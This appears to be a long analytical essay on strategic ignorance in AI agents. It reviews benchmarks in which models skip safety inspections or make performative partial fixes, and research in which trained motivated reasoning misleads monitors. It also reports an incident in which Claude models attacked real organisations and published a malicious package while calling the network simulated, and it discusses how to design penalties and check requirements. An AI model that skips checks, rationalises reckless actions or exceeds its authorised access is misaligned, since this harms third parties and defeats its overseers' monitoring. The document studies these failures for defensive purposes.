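An experimenter can nearly replay a language model's decision by giving it the same choice hundreds of times and changing one sentence of the instructions. A court can't do this with Pentalpha's patent search to see how the company would have behaved if knowledge had carried no penalty. Only a few experiments of this kind have been run on language models so far, all of them recently.

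### Whether models look before they launch

Tafveez's benchmark, SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation), puts a model in charge of launching an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a fraud detector. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns 0. Before launching, the model may inspect safety evidence, such as a clinical validation report. The prompt states how often such reports contain problems, how serious the problems have usually been, and what the inspection costs. If the model inspects, it sees a finding and can then halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead after a partial fix. If it skips the inspection, it launches at once.

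Tafveez combined five fields of work, three probabilities, four levels of severity, five levels of cost and three ways of presenting the evidence, which makes 900 scenarios. Two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and o3) went through each scenario five times. When the prompt offered a named report directly, they inspected it at these rates:

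| Model | Overall | Negligible problems | Severe problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The models responded strongly to how serious a problem might be and much less to how likely it was. Judging by the payoffs, both should matter. If a problem would make the launch fail, inspecting turns a loss of 150 points into 0 whenever there is one, so an inspection is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, before subtracting its cost. When inspecting costs 30 points, a model should skip it if the chance is 10%, because it is worth only 15 points, and inspect if the chance is 40%, because it is worth 60. Inspecting for a negligible problem, such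 as a mislabelled setting that affects nobody, is worth nothing at any probability. The models compared costs with benefits in nearly all the reasons they wrote, but their choices only partly followed such a calculation.

Most of this skipping isn't strategic ignorance. At the four ordinary levels, where inspecting the evidence deducted 0 to 60 points, a model that found a problem could still launch, so only the deduction could leave it worse off. At the fifth level, asking for the evidence could trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project. That gave the models a reason not to ask, yet three of them inspected almost every time, and o3's inspection rate rose as well.

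Skipping affected whether the models halted the launch. When they knew of a finding serious enough to call for a halt, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 halted every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 93.8% of cases, and o3, which looked least often, did so in 88.0%.

### A duty that comes with knowing

A second experiment is closer to the reservoir program's situation. Tafveez took 50 scenarios and changed only the sentences about the cost and consequences of inspecting. In the baseline, inspecting was free, and Tafveez told the model that finding a problem would not by itself trigger a review, a delay or a cancellation. In another version, the model had to address any problem it found by inspecting before launch, and Tafveez warned it that this might delay or cancel the project. A third version kept this duty but left out the warning. Tafveez also ran all three versions with an inspection cost of 60 points.

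| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty that may cancel the launch | 60 points, no duty | 60 points, duty that may cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% | Little change |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 55% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% | Little change |

When inspecting was free, leaving out the warning about cancellation brought o3 back up to 86% and Sonnet 4.6 to 96%, although the duty remained.

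Tafveez concludes that the models generally weren't avoiding evidence because of the duties it would create, since the duty alone mostly didn't deter them from looking. Losing points for looking had a much larger effect, and o3 was responding mainly to the threat to its 100 points. When looking meant losing 60 points, the duty even made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 look more often, perhaps because it made inspection sound like a routine part of the job.

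This is good evidence that models don't dislike duties as such. But strategic ignorance requires only that an agent would lose something by knowing, whether or not it dislikes duties. An agent loses nothing by learning of a duty it can fulfill without giving anything up.

For example, suppose the launch in the prompt has a problem 40% of the time, and an unfixed problem makes it fail one time in five. Launching without looking is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 150 = 80. A model that can look without any loss and has no duty also gets 80, because launching is still worth 50 after it finds a problem, which is better than canceling. But if every problem it finds cancels the launch, looking is worth only 0.6 × 100 = 60. Looking then lowers the model's payoff by 20, entirely because of a rule that applies only when the model knows about a problem.

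When looking was free, removing the duty and the threat of cancellation raised the rate at which o3 looked from 40% to 100%. Since o3 looked once there was no penalty for knowing, it was strategically ignorant in many of these scenarios, regardless of its internal processes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were not, since the same threat didn't affect how often they looked when looking was free.

A follow-up supports treating o3 as an exception. Tafveez reran the cases in which a model had skipped the inspection under a duty, but removed the duty. Without it, o3 inspected in 64% of its 25 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of its 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of its 23. Opus 4.8 had never skipped, so it had no cases to rerun. The GPT-5.5 result is weak evidence because that model had always inspected when doing so lost it no points. Its skips therefore came from scenarios in which inspecting lost it 60 points, and that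 deduction remained after the duty was removed.

We can't infer from the 40% figure how often o3 would avoid evidence elsewhere, because Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios after models had already inspected less often in them when the evidence was vague. o3, the oldest of the four models, was also more sensitive than the others to small changes in the terms on offer, so it may have been reacting more to the word "cancel" than to a calculation like the one above.

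### The reasons the models gave

Each model had to explain its choice in a few sentences, and another language model sorted the explanations into categories. It could label a reason for skipping as strategic ignorance only if the model that made the choice described not knowing as useful, for example because a finding would oblige it to delay the launch. The sorting model never used that label. Two people who independently sorted a sample of 90 explanations agreed with it more than 92% of the time.

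The order of the categories can't explain why the strategic ignorance label never appeared, though Tafveez warns that it may have had an effect. The sorting procedure assigns each explanation to the first category that fits. Explanations that compare costs with benefits count as expected-value reasoning, which every prompt encouraged by supplying numbers, so checking that category first could keep them from being labeled strategic ignorance. But the published procedure checks expected value first only for decisions to inspect. For decisions to skip, it checks strategic ignorance first and expected value last.

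The scenarios explain this better. In most of the main benchmark, staying ignorant only saved a model the price of the inspection, so an honest explanation would not have mentioned any other benefit.

The models' explanations are also an unreliable guide to what caused their decisions. Tafveez took cases in which a model had declined to look through vague background records, and told the model instead that a report might exist. This changed between 48% and 80% of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it. In contrast, when Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. If a model were avoiding evidence for strategic reasons, its explanation might not reveal this.

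### The wiggle room game without a self-image

People who stay ignorant in the moral wiggle room game seem to do so partly to protect their self-image, and it isn't clear that a language model has one. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) describes a plan to test whether such ignorance can arise without a self-image.

A language model plays the game, sometimes with instructions to reason in a particular way and sometimes with no extra instructions. Hua planned 40 runs for each combination of instructions and game, rising to 80 if the first results met a condition fixed in advance. In some runs both payments go to the decider, which removes any reason to look for an excuse. Separately, 100 to 150 people rate how acceptable each possible combination of choices is. In March 2026 Hua added human deciders, who play the usual version, one in which being fair costs more, and one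 in which the selfish choice does more harm.

The registry entry contains no findings. When last updated, on 30 April 2026, it listed the study as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026.

The results may be hard to interpret. If the model always reveals the payoff, the result would fit the view that avoidance depends on self-image, but the model may just have learned that looking is the considerate answer. If it avoids the payoff, it may be imitating people, since its training text contains many human excuses. The runs in which both payments go to the decider help explain avoidance, because in those runs it must have some other cause.

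Small differences will also be hard to detect. In Exley and Kessler's first study, people avoided the facts 13 percentage points more often in the usual game than in a control version where they had nothing to excuse. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a quarter of the time with 40 runs in each condition, and about one time in ten with 80.

### Agents that overlook useful findings

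SAFE's prompts included the option to inspect something, the cost of inspecting, and the probability of finding a problem. But an agent working on a long task has to notice for itself that something deserves a closer look. If it doesn't inspect something, the reason may be inattention rather than strategic ignorance.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents follow up a useful discovery. The researchers put the complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment, using three collections of computer tasks. In two collections, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's own folder. In the third, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers recorded how often an agent came across the solution and how often it did anything with it, such as opening the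 file. They tested three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used or opened the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing faults in software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

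The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. It saw the help page in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

These agents had no penalty to avoid, and using the solution would have earned them a pass. If models so often ignore information that would help them, we shouldn't assume that a model is protecting itself when it ignores evidence of harm. Some agents may have recognised the solution and left it alone because using it looked like cheating, but that explanation fits poorly with the finding that agents used the solution more often when they had more room to think.

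On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with a low reasoning setting and 37% with a high one. With the high setting, it came across the solution more often and was also more likely to use it after seeing it (about 46% of such runs, up from about 18%). Telling agents to investigate every file they found also made them more likely to use the solution. Giving them a special tool for editing files made them better at the tasks but less likely to open a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing out of habit.

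An auditor could help separate inattention from strategic ignorance by varying both how much an agent reasons and the penalty for knowing. An inattentive agent should check more as it reasons more, but an agent that gains by staying ignorant may check less, because more reasoning makes it better at predicting which checks would lower its payoff. If extra reasoning increases checking when there is no penalty but reduces it when there is one, inattention can't be the whole explanation.

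Inattention is already a poor explanation for o3's behaviour in SAFE. The prompt included a direct question about whether o3 wanted to look. When looking was free, o3 answered yes every time if there was no duty, and much less often if there was a duty that might cancel the launch.

### Reasoning towards a trained answer

An agent can look at all the evidence and still reach a conclusion that suits it, through motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in a way that produced such reasoning.

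They trained separate versions of the model for five tasks. In one, the model received harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank, and training rewarded it for complying. In the other four, it advised people on choices between a safe and a risky option, or between a reward now and a larger one later, and training always rewarded the same kind of advice. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. Training went through the questions ten times.

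Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models new questions, along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. The longer the training had gone on, the less often the models followed the constitution. They usually reinterpreted the principles so that they seemed to support the answer that training had rewarded, rather than saying that they were ignoring them. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism.

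To measure this, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher scored 50 of the same pieces by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46.

Howe and Carroll also tested whether this reasoning could mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's work. The monitor, an untrained copy of the same small model, judged whether an answer respected the constitution. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which it caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. These cases increased in number during training in all five tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

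This is a problem for any rule that depends on what an agent believes, if the only evidence of its beliefs is what it writes. Howe and Carroll point out that a model's written reasoning can accurately record how it reached its answer and still mislead the monitor, because the process itself was biased. Checking only whether the reasoning is honest would not reveal that bias.

Howe and Carroll ran each version of the experiment once, so we don't know how much the results would vary. In the four advice tasks, their main prompt asked the model which answer it thought correct before it went through the principles, which encourages it to justify an answer it has already given. A stricter prompt made the models more obedient, but in most tasks obedience still fell as training went on. Developers are also unlikely to train a model entirely on rewards that contradict its later instructions, and Howe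 and Carroll leave open what would happen if only 5% of the training data had such rewards.

### A real network taken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case of disputed reasoning with real victims. In security exercises, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

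In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated and interpreted later evidence to fit that conclusion. It took the 2026 date on the machines as a sign that somebody had staged them. When outside security scanners began to run its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

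Anthropic initially judged that the model had made an arguably reasonable mistake. According to the prompt, nothing was real, and such exercises often include realistic details. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make the model behave as intended.

In September, Anthropic revised this view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. After further tests, it concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

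### Honest error or convenient belief

The belief that the network was simulated was useful to Mythos 5 because, by its own account, the attack was acceptable in a simulation and wrong on the real internet. Its restraint therefore worked like a knowledge-conditioned constraint, which didn't apply as long as the model believed the network was simulated.

Anthropic found evidence of bias in Mythos 5 by showing each piece of information the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps.

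That comparison is less damning than it looks. The fresh copies hadn't read the prompt saying that there was no internet access, and someone who has good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind. But that excuse weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the model began 99% sure that the network was simulated, and that each sign of reality was twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. After seven independent signs, it should have thought it slightly more likely than not that the network was real. (The signs weren't fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could account for many of them.)

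Anthropic's researchers stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often, about 88% of the time, shortly after it settled on its plan. The rate fell to nearly zero as the model continued and saw more signs that the systems were real. It then jumped to about 40% after the model's long working record was condensed for the second time. An honest reasoner should have acknowledged the possibility more often as the evidence came in, and shortening its notes should not have made much difference.

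The model's answers also changed when they were described as private. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% of replies when it was told that its answer was a private note. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Other results suggest that the model's belief that the network wasn't real mattered less than it might seem. Researchers edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, making the network look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the edit. If the model had relied on that belief to justify its actions, weakening the belief should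 have made it more cautious. Its behavior looks more like recklessness, which doesn't require a false belief.

When a line in the record stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never went on to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Strong evidence without such a statement didn't stop it, so its restraint seems to have worked like a threshold rule with a very high threshold. The model never ran a systematic test that might have settled whether the host was on the public internet.

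Habit is another possible cause. Much of Mythos 5's training took place in simulated environments, where it was correct to conclude "this isn't real". Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. The model also tended to continue whatever it was doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more steps had followed.

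Mythos 5 probably first came to think it was in a simulation through honest error, but a bias towards finishing the task better explains why it became more certain as evidence against this grew. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. When it tried to read the model's internal state, it found only weak hints of doubt that the model had not written down. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

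The other two incidents show different kinds of ignorance. An internal research model did test whether its network was real, but wrongly concluded that the network was a copy of the internet. In replays, when researchers told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of losing its original target. This suggests that pressure to finish had helped keep it going.

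Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, but the question of whether it had permission to attack came up in only 1.5% of replays. This is close to deep ignorance, and it ended when researchers raised the question. When they asked whether the model was authorised, it answered in 75% of cases that it was. When they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%.

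Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions. The system combined a version of Opus 4.8, which is not a small model, with a second filter.

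Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That was correct, so the test can't show whether they would mistake a real network for a simulation.

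## Designing constraints that do not reward ignorance

Mythos 5 seems to have held back only when the record contained an explicit statement that its target was on the public internet. A constraint that applies only at near-certainty is easy to escape. We can compare several alternatives using the running example, in which acting gains the agent 10, its credence in harm is 0.3, and the original rule subtracts 50 for acting at a credence of 0.5 or more. A full check that doesn't reduce the agent's payoff gives it an expected 7 under every constraint in the table.

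| Constraint | Best payoff without a check | What the agent does | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 0.5 | 10 | Acts unchecked | 30% |
| Charge of 50 for actual harm | 0 | Checks fully | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 0 | Checks selectively, for 7.4 | 3.7% |
| Threshold of 0.5, with a fine of 5 for skipping the check | 5 | Checks fully, unless a sham check counts | 0 |
| Charge of 50 for harm that a competent check would have found | 0 | Checks fully | 0 |
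| Concern for the harm, which the agent values at −50 | 0 | Checks fully | 0 |

### Charging for harm

A penalty for actual harm removes the gain from ignorance because it applies whether or not the agent knew its act would be harmful. But some harms appear years later, too late to affect the agent's training. A designer might instead penalize expected harm, setting the penalty at 50 times the agent's credence that the act will cause harm.

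This also makes the check worth 7, but only if the agent's credence is accurate. Suppose training pushes the credence down to 0.1 while the true chance of harm stays at 0.3. The agent is then charged 5 for acting instead of 15, so it gains 5 by acting unchecked. If its credence fell to 0, it would be charged nothing and keep the full 10. Training on this charge therefore rewards the bias. Under a charge for actual harm, an agent with a credence of 0.1 would also act, but it would lose 5 on average, so training would correct the bias. A designer could reward accurate credences separately, but would then have to find out whether harm followed, at least for a sample of acts.

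Overseers also have to notice the harm. If they catch fewer than one harmful act in five, a charge of 50 leaves the agent better off acting without checking. They could raise the charge to make up for the harms they miss, but this becomes harder if checking affects how often they catch the agent. Shavell's result that strict liability gives the right incentive to investigate assumes that investigating doesn't change the chance of being caught.

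*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms whose own investigations can expose them to fines. The Coors Brewing Company, for example, reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, an ordinary charge for harm leads such firms to investigate too little. They propose higher fines for firms that haven't investigated, so that every firm's expected fine equals the harm it causes.

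A regulator usually can't see whether a firm has investigated, but it knows how it caught the firm. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the regulator catches 30% of violations by firms that investigated and 15% by firms that didn't. Among the violations it catches, an incriminating document turns up in 70% of cases where the firm investigated and 20% where it didn't. The regulator can therefore fine a firm one and a third times the harm if there is a document and eight times the harm if there isn't. (The article's text gives the smaller fine as one third of the harm, but its arithmetic works only with one and a third.) A firm's expected fine then equals the harm whether or not it investigated. For an AI agent, the log of a check could serve the same purpose as the document.

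If the charge falls on a company rather than entering the agent's objective, insurance can weaken it. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that an insured firm may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is. Suppose an uninformed firm pays a premium of 20, while an informed one pays nothing if its activity is safe and 30, including precautions, if it is dangerous. If both are equally likely, finding out saves 5 on average, but a cautious owner may still prefer paying a certain 20 to risking 30.

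### Lowering the threshold

With a threshold of 0.05, the rule forbids acting without checking, so the agent has a reason to check. It would still prefer a selective test that leaves its credence just under 0.05 after a good result, because such a test would let it act about 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a full check. The selective test now gains the agent only 0.4 more than a full check.

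A low threshold also forbids acts that are worth their risk. If an act gains 10 but might do a harm of 50 to other people, it is worth doing at any credence in harm below 0.2. When no check is available, a threshold of 0.05 blocks all such acts with credences between 0.05 and 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would allow them but also make selective inquiry far more harmful. The agent would earn 8.75 on average and do harm 17.5% of the time, so the expected harm of 0.175 × 50 = 8.75 would cancel its gain.

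A threshold also has to depend on the size of the harm. With a threshold of 0.05, the reservoir program could make a release that had a 1% chance of destroying a town. The designer could set a separate threshold for each combination of harm and benefit, but this requires the same estimates as penalizing expected harm.

### Requiring the check

Designers could keep the original threshold and penalize the agent for acting without running an available check. Skipping the check gains the agent 3, so the penalty must be more than 3 plus whatever the agent loses by running the check. The gain rises with the agent's credence, to almost 5 just below the threshold. A single penalty for all cases must therefore be at least 5 plus the loss from running the check.

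A fine of that size will sometimes lead the agent to run checks that aren't worth running. At a credence of 0.01, a check that costs 1 prevents an expected net loss of only 0.01 × (50 − 10) = 0.4, but the agent would run it to avoid the fine.

The rule must also specify how accurate the check has to be. Otherwise the agent could use a sham check that passes everything. Its credence that the act is harmful would stay at 0.3, and it would earn 10 minus the cost of the sham. If the rule requires a test that catches 95% of harmful acts, the agent can gain little by choosing the weakest test allowed. With that test, it would earn 7.15 and do harm in 1.5% of cases.

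Some models already respond to safety problems with what looks like formal compliance. In Tafveez's benchmark, a model that found a problem could launch after a partial fix. Another language model sorted the reasons given for these partial fixes and labelled them "performative" if they acknowledged the problem without concretely resolving it. It gave that label to 94% of o3's reasons, 91% of GPT-5.5's, 64% of Opus 4.8's and 20% of Sonnet 4.6's. These figures are approximate because the labels were less reliable than those for the decision to inspect, but they suggest that a rule should specify what counts as fixing a problem as well as what counts as looking for one.

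The agent must also check before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that contained a reason to stop. When a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, the agent sometimes cancelled the flight before looking for a seat. If there was none, the user had no flight. The paper sorts an agent's tools into those that look things up, those that verify, and those that change something. A developer could use these categories to lock the tools that change something until the right verification tool has returned a good result.

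### Judging by what a competent check would have found

An overseer can penalize the agent for any harm that a competent, independent check would have predicted, whether or not the agent ran one. This standard, known as constructive knowledge, excuses harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which a penalty for all harm would not. Suppose acting gains the agent 10 and is harmful 30% of the time, and the best available check catches 90% of harmful acts with no false alarms. If the agent loses 50 whenever it acts and that check would have raised an alarm, acting unchecked is worth 10 − 0.27 × 50 = −3.5. Running the check and acting only when it raises no alarm is worth 0.73 × 10 = 7.3, though the agent still does harm 3% of the time without being penalized.

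A charge much smaller than 50 can still remove the gain from ignorance, which is only 10 for each harm that a full check would have stopped. Any charge above 10 per such harm cancels the gain at any starting credence, and also works against selective inquiry. If the check costs the agent something, the charge has to be higher, and a charge equal to the full harm gives the right incentive. For example, if a check costs 1 and finds every harm, this charge makes checking worthwhile for the agent once its credence passes 0.025, which is also when the check begins to save more than it costs.

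Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a related rule, "inverse negligence", which adds a fine when the regulator finds a harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. This penalizes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more severely if it knew about a harm and left it. The regulator has to know which harms a firm would have found worth fixing, but not whether the firm investigated.

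The overseer doesn't have to repeat every check. In the running example, a charge of 500 would remove the gain if the overseer audited slightly more than one act in fifty. If the check is quick, the overseer can instead run it before every act and apply the rule to the result. The agent then no longer decides whether to inquire, at least about the harms the overseer has thought of.

This remedy depends on a competent independent check. An agent more capable than its overseer might foresee a harm that the standard check misses, and the rule would then excuse harm the agent knew about. Designers would also need to keep a rule against knowingly doing harm. They would have to decide which checks count as available too, and Perrier's score is one attempt to do this.

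### Giving the agent concern for the harm

The remaining remedy is to make avoiding the harm one of the agent's goals. Checking for harm then helps the agent meet its goal, and the designer doesn't have to foresee every way of getting around a rule. The goal still has to cover the right harms, because a reservoir program that aimed to protect the fields but not the fish would have no reason to simulate the effects on fish.

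A fairly weak concern about the harm is enough to make the agent run a free check. Under the original threshold rule, an agent that values the harm at −12 expects 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 from acting unchecked and 7 from checking first, so it would skip a check that lowered its expected utility by more than 0.6. An agent that values the harm at −50 would refrain rather than act unchecked, and would accept a loss of up to 7 to run the check.

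How much an agent will give up to run a check is therefore a better test of its concern than whether it will run a free one. Most of the models that Tafveez studied did poorly on this test. They always inspected when doing so was free and created no duty, but did so far less often when they had to give up 60 points. In a separate experiment, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection and changed one fact at a time. Making the inspection free led the models to inspect in 91% to 100% of these cases, and making the possible problem more serious did so in 79% to 100%. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% changed 66% of Opus 4.8's decisions, but only 9% to 30% of the other three models' decisions. An agent that cared about expected harm should respond to both the chance of a problem and its seriousness.

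These results don't show whether any of the models cared about the people affected. A failed launch lost the model 150 points, so a model that cared only about its points would also inspect more when a serious problem seemed likely to make the launch fail. A cleaner experiment would keep the points the same and vary only how many people the launch might hurt and how badly. It could also test whether the model checks the consequences after acting, while there is still time to help. A reservoir program that cared about the farmers would run the simulation even after releasing the water, because it could still warn them.

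The main difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If developers train it on such tests, it may learn to spend effort on checks only in situations that resemble the tests. Good results would be most convincing in unfamiliar settings that give the model no sign of being watched, but those are also the hardest settings to create.

An agent that really cares about harm might also refuse instructions or act on its own judgement of what is harmful. Its operators still need a way to stop it when that judgement is wrong.

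### Agents that ignore some consequences on purpose

Some researchers have proposed agents that deliberately leave certain consequences out of their decisions. The best-developed proposal is "Lonely CDT" (LCDT), a version of causal decision theory. In causal decision theory, an agent judges each act by what it would cause. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that starts with an ordinary causal model of the world. Before each decision, the agent cuts the last link in every path from its act to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then treats those decisions as though it could not change them.

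The constraint is meant to prevent deception, which works by changing someone else's decisions. An agent that expects to have no effect on its overseer's decisions has no reason to fake good behavior in training so that it can misbehave after release.

The proposal severely limits what an agent will do. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to make any difference. Its designers suggest using it mainly to imitate other reasoners, which doesn't require influencing anyone. The protection against deception also depends on the agent's model labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person only as physical parts, the agent can expect to influence those parts and may deceive the person.

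One reader of the proposal also pointed out that an LCDT agent would accept terrible effects on other agents in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later self will make the same decisions regardless. A defender replied that the agent would do this openly during training, so developers could see the problem and correct it. Another objection was that the agent's beliefs become inconsistent. If it burns somebody's kite, it must still expect the owner to choose between moving the kite left and right. The defender accepted the inconsistency because it appears only when the agent makes decisions and doesn't affect how it learns about the world.

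LCDT would remove some reasons for strategic ignorance. The agent would gain nothing by staying ignorant to influence a rival or restrain its later self, because it assumes it cannot influence either. But it would also have little reason to check for harms that depend on what other people decide. Suppose a fast release of water might lead a ferryman to attempt a dangerous crossing. An LCDT version of the reservoir program would assume that the release could not affect his decision, so it would gain nothing by simulating his reaction, even if it cared about his safety.

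Such an agent learns with a model that includes its effects on people and makes decisions with one that leaves those effects out. A threshold rule applied to the decision model would not register the danger to the ferryman even if the learning model predicted it with near certainty, so designers would have to apply the rule to the learning model.

### Penalties on thinking

Another proposal is to penalize an agent for thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that an agent penalized for searching for better plans will accept one that is good enough instead of searching for an extreme one. The post compares this to a machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays for each ticket and, after stopping, cashes in the highest. If tickets cost 0.02 each, the player should stop after getting one worth at least 0.8. If they cost 0.08, the player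 should stop at 0.6.

Such a penalty would discourage selective inquiry through long series of small tests, but it would not deter an agent from skipping a check, because skipping takes almost no thought. It would also penalize honest checks. Suppose an agent faces a penalty of 50 for actual harm and has a credence of 0.1 that acting would cause it. Acting unchecked is worth 5 and a full check is worth 9, so the agent would normally check. If the thinking penalty for the check is 5, checking is worth only 4, so the agent will act unchecked and do harm one time in ten. The effect of the 60-point price in SAFE suggests that this concern is realistic.

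Designers could exempt safety checks from the penalty, but an agent could then do its other planning as part of a "check". The post discusses a similar escape, where an agent hands its thinking to another program that the penalty doesn't cover. It suggests that the penalty could partly prevent this, because an agent that accepts the first good enough plan may never find the escape. But this protection fails over time if the chance of escape at each step stays constant. At 1% per step, the agent has about a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps. After escaping, it would go back to searching for the best possible plan.

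It is also difficult to separate thinking about a plan from carrying it out, since both use computation. A penalty strong enough to limit the search might therefore push the agent towards plans that are simple to carry out, whether or not they are safe. The post presents the idea as a direction for research and says a straightforward version is unlikely to produce stable results.

### When to stop checking

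Rules that require checks can produce the opposite problem, an agent that never stops checking. But suppose the agent in the running example has tests that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. One pass lowers its credence in harm from 30% to about 4.5%, and a second lowers it to about 0.5%, so even a very strict threshold requires only a few tests.

But tests often share a weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent's simulator has a flaw that makes it pass every act. However many times the agent runs it, its credence in harm can't fall below about 0.85%. Under a threshold of 0.5%, the agent could test forever without gaining permission to act. A rule against "serious harm" of any kind creates a similar problem, because the agent can always think of another harm to check for.

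Penalizing an agent for actual harm avoids excessive checking, because the agent has a reason to stop once another check is unlikely to prevent enough harm to justify the effort. For rules that require checks, designers can limit the amount of checking and specify what the agent does when it reaches the limit. If the act is easy to reverse, the agent might go ahead and watch the results. Otherwise, it could ask a person.

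Developers need to measure excessive caution as well as recklessness. Liu and colleagues do this with 263 pairs of tasks that are nearly identical, except that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 scored below 50%. Models' ability to stop at the right time was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks, so developers can't assume that more capable models will learn when to stop automatically.

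### Keeping an excuse for honest ignorance

A rule that excused nothing would be harsh on people and could also train a program to behave badly. An agent that is heavily penalized for a harm it couldn't have predicted may learn to avoid a whole category of useful acts, or to hide the damage. Some excuse for honest ignorance therefore seems sensible, as long as it doesn't reward agents for staying ignorant.

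The running example leaves room for a large discount on the penalty when the agent didn't know it was doing harm. Suppose the penalty for knowingly doing harm is 50. If checking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, the agent gains from ignorance only when the discount exceeds 80%, because the penalty for each unknowing harm is then below 10. If checking reduces the payoff by 1, the limit is about 73%. So a partial excuse for someone who suspected harm but hadn't made up their mind, of the kind Peels defends, need not encourage ignorance.

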